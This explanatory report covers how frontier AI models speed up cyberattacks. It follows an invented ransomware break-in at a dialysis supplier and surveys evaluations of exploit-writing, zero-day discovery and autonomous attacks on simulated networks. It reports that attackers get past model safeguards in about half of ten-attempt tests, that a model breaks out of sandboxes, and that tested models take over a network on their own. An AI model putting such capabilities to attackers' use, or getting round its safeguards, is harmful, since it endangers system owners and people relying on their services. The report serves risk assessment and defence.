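# Cybersecurity risks of rapidly deployed AI systems and how they compound other threats

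## How cyberattacks work and what has to be judged

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system against its owner's wishes, usually to steal from it or damage it. Harder attacks have always required people with rare and expensive skills. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time, now do a growing part of that work by reading software, finding flaws in it and writing code to exploit them. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair the flaws first. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists faster repair among the benefits and lower barriers for attackers among the risks.

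When such a model is ready, its developer has to decide whether and how to release it, and a regulator may have a say. They and their critics all have to judge how much cyber risk releasing the model now would create, compared with releasing it later or to fewer people. Releasing a dangerous model can add little risk if equally good models are already free to download, while a less capable model might add a lot if it is the first to do a particular job cheaply.

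In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because attackers could have used it to exploit both undiscovered flaws and known ones that nobody had yet fixed, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. It instead gave early access to large technology, security and financial organisations, the Linux Foundation, and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair the most important software before comparable tools spread. Whether this head start is likely to be enough depends on how attacks unfold.

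### An invented break-in

An imaginary wholesaler delivers dialysis supplies to forty clinics and employs one IT administrator. Staff who work from home log in through a gateway, an internet-facing device at the edge of the company's network.

The gateway's software has a vulnerability, a flaw that in certain conditions lets a stranger in without a password. *Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, defines the term as any set of conditions that lets someone break a system's security rules. This includes poor setup choices as well as programming mistakes.

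The flaw is called a zero-day while the gateway's maker does not know about it, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. The wholesaler can do little about a zero-day except expose fewer machines to the internet. In February a researcher reports the flaw, and on 1 March the maker publishes a patch, a corrected version of the software. The flaw is now an N-day, meaning that it is publicly known and has a fix, but it is still dangerous to anyone who has not installed the patch. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old version with the new one to see where the flaw was. Installing the patch means locking everyone out for an evening, so the administrator schedules it for 20 March. The nineteen days between the patch's release and its installation are the wholesaler's patch gap.

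Meanwhile, a criminal group is scanning the internet for gateways of this make. They are easy to find, but the group lacks an exploit, which is working code that turns the flaw into access. If its one good programmer needs four weeks to write the exploit, it is ready on 29 March. By then the wholesaler has patched, and the group moves on to somebody slower. If a model writes the exploit in a day, the group gets in on 2 March, even though the flaw is the same and the administrator has done nothing differently.

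The group has done no harm yet. It controls one device and knows nothing about the network behind it. It looks around and finds an old script that contains an administrator's password. This is also a vulnerability, but it is in the company's own set-up, so no software maker will send a patch for it. The password opens the server that holds the orders and the backups. The group leaves itself a second way in, in case someone closes the first. It copies the customer records and searches them for anything it could use for blackmail. Then it scrambles the files and the backups with ransomware and asks for money, and the next morning the clinics start phoning about their deliveries.

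The attack chain is the whole sequence of steps from first access to the attacker's goal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical attack in much the same order, but starts slightly earlier, with the search for a target.

Some of these steps never required much skill. Anyone can scan, and Bengio and colleagues note that underground markets sell ransomware and ready-made AI attack tools. But according to PauseAI's *Cybersecurity risks from frontier AI models*, only highly specialised hackers could find a zero-day, and the spyware Pegasus cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Writing a reliable exploit took similar expertise, as did finding a way through an unfamiliar network without setting off an alarm, which can take days of trial and error.

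Models have improved most at finding vulnerabilities and engineering exploits. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) says they have "reportedly" cut the time this work takes from months to hours. According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, the best models a year earlier could find flaws but could not reliably exploit them, while Mythos Preview consistently breaks out of sandboxes, the sealed-off areas where browsers and operating systems run untrusted code. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own model, but Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Mythos Preview. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, records a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

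The routine steps of an attack matter too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in 2025 that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to research victims, trick people into giving them access, write basic malware and process stolen data. In the wholesaler's case, processing stolen data means reading customer records for blackmail material, which might once have taken someone a week.

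None of this requires a new kind of attack. In November 2026, NCSC head Richard Horne warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, which he attributed to attackers now being able to find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities at enormous scale (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). The agency's annual review similarly concludes, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to help them achieve those goals faster and more efficiently.

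Break-ins like the wholesaler's were becoming more common anyway. Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of real breaches. In the 2026 edition, 31% of them began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. This was the first time in the study's 19 years that exploits were a more common way in than stolen passwords, as Help Net Security noted in *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Verizon's researchers mainly blame organisations that cannot keep up with patching. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, before the AI models that now cause most alarm, so those models cannot explain the rise. The researchers expect newer models to make things worse, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

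### Models, agents and weights

An AI model is a trained program that takes in and produces text, code or images. What it has learned is stored in its weights, also called parameters, which are a very large set of numbers. By itself, a model only responds to input. An agent is a model with tools, such as a browser or a command line, that takes many steps toward a goal on its own. It runs something, reads the result and picks what to try next. In the wholesaler's case, an attacker could go beyond asking a model how people search a network for passwords and have an agent do the search. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cautions that connecting models to tools exposes risks that are hard to observe in the model alone, so a developer who tests only the model may miss them.

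A closed model stays on its developer's computers. Customers reach it through an app or an API, an interface that lets their own programs send it requests. The developer can see these requests and cut customers off. It can also add safeguards, meaning training that makes the model refuse certain requests, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account bans. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarised tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Safeguards are still useful even when attackers can get past them, because each attempt gives the developer a chance to notice.

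Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where the developer can't see the requests. Attackers can retrain it until it stops refusing. Publication is also permanent. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it and post it elsewhere. Nor can the developer make anyone install a safer version. Suppose a company learns three weeks after release that its model writes exploits far better than the tests had suggested. It could tighten the filters on a closed model or withdraw it, but if the weights are public, it can do little more than issue a warning. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to wait before publishing weights than before opening a closed service, even when the two models are equally capable.

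Attacks on AI systems, such as hiding instructions in a web page that an agent will read, are a separate subject from attacks that people carry out with AI. *Frontier AI’s Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) makes the same distinction.

### From three conditions to four estimates

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to forbid the training of models able to find zero-days, describes a scenario in which a virus carries many zero-days at once and can infect almost any computer. It says this can happen only if the ability to find zero-days exists, people who would misuse that ability get access to it, and the flaws are still unpatched when those people attack. All three conditions need some adjustment, but they are useful well beyond this scenario because the harm can't happen if any one of them fails, and because people can estimate each at least roughly.

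**The ability exists.** It is better to estimate which steps of an attack chain a model can complete, how reliably, and with how much expert help than to test only for zero-days. The wholesaler fell to an N-day and a carelessly stored password, and real cases look similar. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Testers measure a model's ability partly in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. Two models have now solved the hardest range the AI Security Institute has built, which has no planted flaw (KBY Technologies, 2026, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*).

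People disagree about how much warning to expect. PauseAI says capabilities can jump quite suddenly. *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 testimony, says today's cyber capabilities follow a long-standing trend and were not an unexpected jump. If the Forum is right, a developer can roughly forecast what its next model will do and alert defenders before the model exists, but if PauseAI is right, developers may discover a new capability only when they test the finished model.

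**It reaches people who would misuse it.** PauseAI names three routes: somebody leaks the weights, the developer publishes them, or the developer is itself malicious. A customer can also talk a closed model past its safeguards or buy access from an unauthorised seller, which is the most ordinary route but isn't on PauseAI's list. The NCSC's November warning named both cheap open models and illegal API resellers, so both routes are in use. The quantity to estimate is how many ill-intentioned people get the ability, and when. That depends largely on the open-weight lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, which Bengio and colleagues put at less than a year in early 2026. The likelihood of theft is harder to estimate. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may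 not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

**The flaws are still unpatched.** PauseAI gives two reasons to expect this once a model is widely available. Writing, releasing and installing a fix takes far longer than attacking, and an attacker needs only one vulnerability, while defenders must find them all. There is good evidence for the first reason. The average time to fully resolve critical vulnerabilities rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Verizon figures quoted in the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. The second reason is only partly right. One flaw let the criminals through the wholesaler's gateway, but they also needed the password in the script and backups they could reach. If the administrator had kept a backup offline, the company could have restored its orders without paying.

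The estimate therefore depends on how long attackers take to get a working exploit compared with how long defenders take to install the fix. AI helps both sides find flaws faster. Horne credited it with helping vendors find and fix flaws faster than ever, and said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a very widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Each patch protects those who install it, but also gives attackers a hint about the flaw in systems that remain unpatched.

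The three conditions concern whether an attack succeeds. A fourth estimate covers **what further harm follows**, since the same attack chain can end in a nuisance or a disaster depending on what relies on the last machine it reaches. The wholesaler loses some weeks of trade and perhaps a ransom, but its clinics may run out of dialysis supplies, and their patients had no part in any decision about gateways. PauseAI gives the examples of oil pipelines, power grids, banks and military equipment.

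It makes sense to take the estimates in this order, since each limits how much the next one matters. If a model cannot complete any step that attackers were finding difficult, how fast it spreads matters little. If it can, the next question is whether attackers have actually gained from such models, because a test result is only a prediction about them. Then comes the speed of spread compared with the speed of patching, and then the damage. Only then can the benefit of holding a model back be estimated. A six-month delay helps a great deal if software makers spend it fixing flaws and their customers install the fixes, but much less if an equally capable open-weight model appears in the second month. Delay also deprives the wholesaler's administrator of the model's help.

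Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for what a release adds to the risk already posed by existing models and other technologies, and they warn that small additions can add up over successive releases. Suppose one model cuts the time to write an exploit from 28 days to 22, and the next cuts it from 22 to 16. The first makes no difference to the wholesaler, but the second lets the criminals in because it brings the time below the wholesaler's 19 days, even though its developer could fairly say that it was only a little better than the previous model.

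## Measuring what a model can do in a cyberattack

Testers can't let a model attack real companies to find out how dangerous it is, so they build substitutes. The easiest to build is a puzzle that needs one skill and has one right answer. The hardest is an imitation of a whole company network, which can take months. A model can do very well on the puzzles and still make no progress on the network, so it matters which kind of test a claim about its abilities is based on.

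According to the AI Security Institute, the best models available in 2024 could barely complete beginner-level tasks. That summer, in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, an AI agent found and fixed a flaw in the SQLite database by itself. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as an early milestone.

### Single-skill tasks

Most single-skill tests are capture-the-flag challenges, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The tester hides a string of text, the flag, in a vulnerable program or server, and the model passes if it returns the string. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

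No model could complete an expert-tier task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time in AISI's first test of it. When AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the average success rates were 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by more than the gap between it and GPT-5.5, so the order of the top two means little. Both were also fast on some tasks. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to complete a reverse-engineering task that might take a human expert 12 hours.

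Even the expert tier is much easier than a real attack, because the tester has already picked the target, guaranteed that it contains a weakness and removed everything irrelevant. The criminals who broke into the wholesaler had to find a script containing a password on a network they had never seen, whereas in a capture-the-flag version of this problem the tester would give them the script.

Many of these tasks are also now too easy for the best models. According to The Decoder, every current frontier model has fully solved AISI's basic ones since at least February 2026. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test of the model OpenAI released in September 2026, Astra averaged 100% on single-skill challenges in both network attack and vulnerability research. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, had scored 94% and 85%. On evasion, the skill of staying undetected, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.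 This flat score is at least as informative as the two perfect ones, because an intruder who is detected in the first hour may never reach the backups.

### The cyber time horizon

Percentages on different sets of tasks can't be compared directly, so AISI also reports a model's cyber time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert, not the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a rate of 80% and puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. If a task resembles AISI's and would take an expert 16 minutes, that model should complete it four times in five.

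To find a horizon, AISI first gives every task a length. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. Then it runs the model on all of them and looks for the length at which the success rate drops to 80%. The usual way to do this, which the research non-profit METR worked out for software tasks, is to fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

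P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes an expert time t. H is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 60 minutes and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, because 1 / (1 + 15/60) = 0.8. Its horizon is therefore one hour at a 50% success rate but 15 minutes at an 80% rate, and headlines often leave out the rate.

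AISI estimates the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizon of the most capable model at each date. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every D months, it is H₀ × 2^(m/D) after m months. AISI estimated D at 8 months in November 2025 and cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026.

That revision makes a large difference within two years. A 16-minute horizon that doubles every 8 months reaches 128 minutes after two years. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it reaches about nine hours, which is more than a working day of expert effort.

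Other estimates are similar. METR's data on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, estimated 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also checked whether its 4.7-month estimate depended on a single model, and found that leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

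Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both of AISI's trends by a wide margin, and the method largely stopped working. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The method fits a curve to the fall in success as tasks get longer, and without that fall the upper end of the estimate is close to guesswork. The models did this well even though AISI allowed them only 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) so that it could compare new results with old ones. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon at all.

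AISI said at the time that it couldn't tell whether the two models were a one-off or part of a faster trend. By December 2026, AISI had raised its forecasts repeatedly and saw no evidence of a slowdown, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

### Writing exploits

In an exploit-writing test, the tester tells the model about a real flaw, usually one the software's makers have since fixed, and asks for working code that exploits it. The criminals at the wholesaler's gateway waited four weeks for code like this.

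Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same experiment with Mythos Preview, only a couple of months after Opus 4.6's release. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically for this, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

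No public test was hard enough to measure the new model properly, but two appeared within weeks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes both. ExploitBench, built by Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 fixed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge. It divides exploit writing into 16 abilities in five tiers, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. A program grades the results and replays the harder exploits with a different memory layout each time, so an exploit that depends on a particular memory address fails. Every model could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41, and no other model reached it on any of them with the standard tools.

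That lead did not last long. According to Alex Goryachev, OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from its predecessor's 78.5%. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that Astra scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Astra may have learned some of the older flaws in training, since they and exploits for them had been public for years. The new flaws may also be harder. ExploitBench's makers chose flaws that they knew or strongly suspected would give an attacker full control, and the newer set may include some that cannot. Whatever the reason, the 39.0% score is the better guide to how Astra would perform on newly disclosed flaws.

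The second test, ExploitGym, is broader. It contains 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many other open-source programs, and a model has to run code that the target's security should forbid. With two hours per flaw and some standard protections turned off, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times through the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. GPT-6 Astra later scored 42.4%. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the benchmark's developers think that only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited in this way in the default setting. If the same limit applies to Astra's test, the model exploited about two-thirds of the exploitable flaws.

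Anthropic also has a test, SCONE-bench, that measures damage in dollars. Models try to steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, in a simulation. On 12 contracts that real thieves had robbed in 2026, Mythos Preview took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model, mostly because it was the only model to break all 12. A single contract that holds a lot of money can greatly change the total, so the dollar figure probably exaggerates the difference in skill.

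Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit-writing, into a single index and plotted its trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Many of the underlying scores come from the developers' own reports, but the jump is too large to attribute easily to self-reporting.

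None of these tests measures whether a model can find a flaw itself or continue an attack after the code runs on one machine. At that point, the wholesaler's attackers had only a gateway.

### Finding flaws that nobody knew about

Anthropic turned to searching real software for zero-days mainly because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has found yet. The searches are also useful because the software's makers can fix the flaws that are found.

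Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access. They gave Mythos Preview a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability, then let it read the code and experiment. To keep hundreds of copies from finding the same bug, they first had the model rank every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting, then gave each copy a different file. A final copy read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and worth attention.

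Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of zero-days from a few weeks of this work, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It describes three, which the makers have since fixed:

- In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger crash a machine just by connecting to it.
- In FFmpeg, which a great many programs use to play video, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times.
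- In the Linux kernel it found several flaws and chained them together, so that someone with an ordinary user's access could take complete control of the machine.

The Linux case is the most worrying of the three, even though the attacker needs a foothold first. Crashing a machine is disruptive and sometimes expensive, but it doesn't give an attacker access. Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. They also report that Mythos Preview tried and failed to write a working exploit for a flaw in software that keeps virtual machines apart.

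The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but as Anthropic warns, that figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knows in advance which run will succeed. Still, a ransomware gang could afford $20,000. The attacker may not need security training either. Anthropic engineers with no security background asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a system remotely, and by morning they had a complete, working exploit.

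Outsiders could not check most of the "thousands" of potential flaws when Anthropic published, because software makers had patched fewer than 1% of them and it would have been irresponsible to print the details of the others. Professional reviewers had checked 198 reports, agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and coming within one level in 98%. The larger totals assume that the unchecked reports are as good. Anthropic also published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that it can later prove it had them in April, but a fingerprint can't show how serious a flaw is.

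The researchers also concentrated on mistakes in how programs handle memory, partly because a tool can confirm them automatically. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about other kinds of flaws, such as the password somebody at the wholesaler left in a script.

Epoch AI is unsure whether Mythos Preview finds more flaws than earlier models would have found for the same money. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and more searching finds more flaws with any model. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did noticeably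 better than the earlier tools.

One of Anthropic's internal tests compares models on more equal terms. The company gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash it caused on a five-tier scale. Opus 4.6 reached the mildest tier at most 175 times, the second tier about 100 times, and the third tier once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the first two tiers and gained full control of ten fully patched programs. It was better at finding flaws, but it improved more at exploiting them, which fits Epoch AI's conclusion that the clearest advance was in writing exploits. This ability also helps defenders, because a model that can exploit a flaw can show that the flaw is real, so maintainers waste less time on false alarms.

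### Attacking a whole simulated network

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine the separate skills. AISI's *The Last Ones* simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with no passwords and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database, finding weaknesses, stealing logins and moving between machines along the way. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

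Small failure rates compound over a long attack. If a model gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time, and one failure ends the attack, it completes only about 3% of its attempts. At 98% per step, it completes about half. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often go back and try something else, but this compounding explains why a model can score well on single-skill tasks and still almost always fail on a cyber range.

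Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts at first, and AISI later reported 3 of 10. Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack the equipment itself. A newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received later, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

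Neither range had defenders, and both had little defensive software. Models started with access to the network and were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, and began building a harder test.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network has three separately managed groups of Windows machines, for corporate use, management and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that monitors each machine for malicious behaviour. AISI had planted a route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one. The model's only instruction was to gain administrative control of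 the research systems.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two models had done it.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That figure made headlines, but a typical run cost more than three times as much. AISI was most struck that the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

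Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of reliability, but by the usual 95% standard, the true success rate could still be as low as about 78%. All twelve runs also attacked the same network, Zero Energy, so they show how reliably the model beats that network. Its success rate might be different on a network with other weaknesses.

### Why the results can be too high or too low

The most serious limitation of Zero Energy is that it had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice odd behaviour and remove the intruder. GPT-6.2 Astra typically spent more than fifteen hours inside, which might give a company with staff on duty plenty of time to catch it. Irregular's flat evasion scores for GPT-6 Astra also suggest that the models have not improved at hiding. But a range without defenders is fairly realistic for a target like the wholesaler, whose only administrator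 goes home in the evening.

A misconfigured router also gave the models a head start that AISI had not intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords, but AISI accepts that they effectively began with an attacker's foothold in the network. In the wholesaler's case, the test would have started with the criminals already past the gateway. The test is therefore good evidence of how well models can move through a network, but weak evidence of whether they can break into one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

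*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further caveats from AISI's technical report. AISI had turned off some Windows security features, including one that protects login secrets, because they worked badly in the simulation. The machines lacked patches issued from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A small network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search, so its size could have made the attack harder or easier.

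AISI says it had also switched off the models' safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to talk its models into forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, at least one of ten attempts would have a better than even chance of getting through if the attempts were independent, but in practice they are not. A monitored account may also be shut down before the tenth attempt, and a whole attack needs the model's help at many points. A test without safeguards therefore overstates what an ordinary customer can do with the public version. It is the right test of what someone who has stolen the model could do, and a reasonable preview of open-weight models, which AISI found trailing the closed ones by 4 to 7 months.

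Other testing choices lower scores, and AISI describes its results as a lower bound. Testers limit tokens to save money and keep results comparable, but a determined attacker could exceed that limit. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the cap of 100 million tokens. A model's score also depends on the prompt and on the scaffold, the software that runs its commands and returns the results. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or better prompting, so its score of zero is weaker evidence than the two perfect scores. The models also worked without internet access or human guidance, and AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker who could step in whenever the model got stuck.

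That is a fair description of the models' raw ability, but not of the whole risk. More tokens and better tools would raise a model's score on Zero Energy, while adding a competent security team might lower it, and nobody has yet published a test that shows by how much.

### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

Developers use results like these to decide how dangerous a model is under their own rules. OpenAI's rules are in its Preparedness Framework, and "Critical" is the top rating for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, a model can reach it in either of two ways:

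- With no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many critical systems that are in real use and well hardened, and write working exploits for them.
- It can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below "Critical". Shortly before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI said it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for the model, and at the release in September it said the model met that threshold. Both GPT-6.2 models, released in November, have the same rating. AISI says its results support that rating.

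The public evidence is much stronger for the second route than for the first. Zero Energy fits the second closely, since the models received only a goal and found a path that nobody had planted. Goryachev reports that GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws during OpenAI's testing, but the first route requires finding them in many critical systems. Either route is enough for the rating, so it could be right based on the second alone.

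Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found that it could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI watched the same model take over a network that followed many standard defensive practices. Both findings can be true if Zero Energy, which had nobody on watch and some protections off, was harder to attack than most companies' networks but easier than the best-defended ones. In that case, the rating is less informative about the danger to a bank with a large security team than about the danger to a firm like the wholesaler.

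### A steady trend or a sudden jump

In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum told Congress that the newest models' capabilities were in line with the existing trend. Among its evidence was an early 2025 forecast by researchers that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% in early 2026. The leading models reached around 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. The Forum also cited zero-days that AI had found in 2025. That spring, a Berkeley team used the models then available to find 15 in open-source software, and in the summer Google reported that its Big Sleep agent had found about 20.

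Britain's AISI calls the results from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 a "step-change", but says it is too early to tell whether the new pace will last. In December, after Zero Energy, Britain's NCSC used the same phrase in the title of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Anthropic, a member of the Forum, also calls Mythos Preview's exploit-writing a step-change.

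The two sides are partly measuring different things. The Forum's examples concern general programming and finding flaws, where earlier models were already good. The clearest jump is in writing exploits, which the Forum's trend lines don't cover. SWE-bench is also poorly suited to showing a jump, because scores cannot pass 100%. Scoring 93% instead of the forecast 87% almost halves the failures. Epoch AI's seven-month figure is therefore better evidence on exploit-writing, and it favours AISI. The Forum also gave its testimony before anyone had solved Zero Energy.

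Steady progress on individual steps can also produce a sudden jump in completed attacks. A model whose success rate per step rises from 90% to 98% goes from almost never finishing a 32-step attack to finishing about half the time. Something like this may explain the change on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved every completed run. AISI follows these trends closely and was still surprised. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post quoted by Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

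A developer that relies on the trend may therefore forecast its next model's score on single-skill tasks quite well but fail to predict when whole attacks will start to work. It has to run the long tests on the finished model, and again when the model changes. The newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the success rate on The Last Ones, but it had the same name as the old version.

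## Checking what attackers have done with AI so far

A model that can take over a simulated company network would probably help real intruders, but its test scores can't show whether it has. To find out, researchers have to compare what attackers did with AI to what they could have done without it, a difference they call uplift. Uplift is easy to overestimate, because a criminal who has a model write a phishing email might have written an equally good one without it.

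### Who could gain, and in what way

Suppose three attackers want to get into the dialysis wholesaler's network. A student with no training couldn't do it alone, so if the student gets through the gateway with a model's help, the whole break-in is uplift. The criminal group would have broken into some company anyway, but with a model it can attack more companies, sooner and with fewer people. A foreign intelligence service could have got in without help, so it mostly saves staff time, which it can spend on another target.

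A rough formula keeps these gains apart:

expected harm per year = N × a × p × d

N is the number of attackers, a is the number of attempts each makes per year, p is the share of attempts that succeed, and d is the average damage per success. Extra skill raises p, and it also raises N if it enables more people to become attackers. Speed and low cost raise a. If a gang makes 20 attempts a year and succeeds once, an agent that lets it make 200 attempts at the same success rate gives it ten successes. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the gang will have tried the easiest targets first.

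Experiments that give volunteers a fixed set of targets and a fixed number of hours mainly measure p, so they can show no uplift even while attackers are causing more harm by making more attempts.

Some research, including *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), uses "uplift" only for the help a model gives a person working alongside it, and treats attacks that the model carries out by itself as a separate danger. But someone who gets a finished break-in by typing one sentence has gained the most from AI, so comparing what attackers can do with and without it makes sense in both cases.

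In late 2025, experts expected the weakest attackers to gain most from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) collected estimates from human experts and from language models playing the part of experts. Expected harm rose most for phishing by the least capable attackers, because models could already personalise emails and research the recipients. It fell for espionage by the most capable attackers and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The language models' explanation was that the AI tools of the time would create extra work for skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them, but this is AI-generated reasoning about AI. The estimates of total risk rose when the researchers assumed more capable AI.

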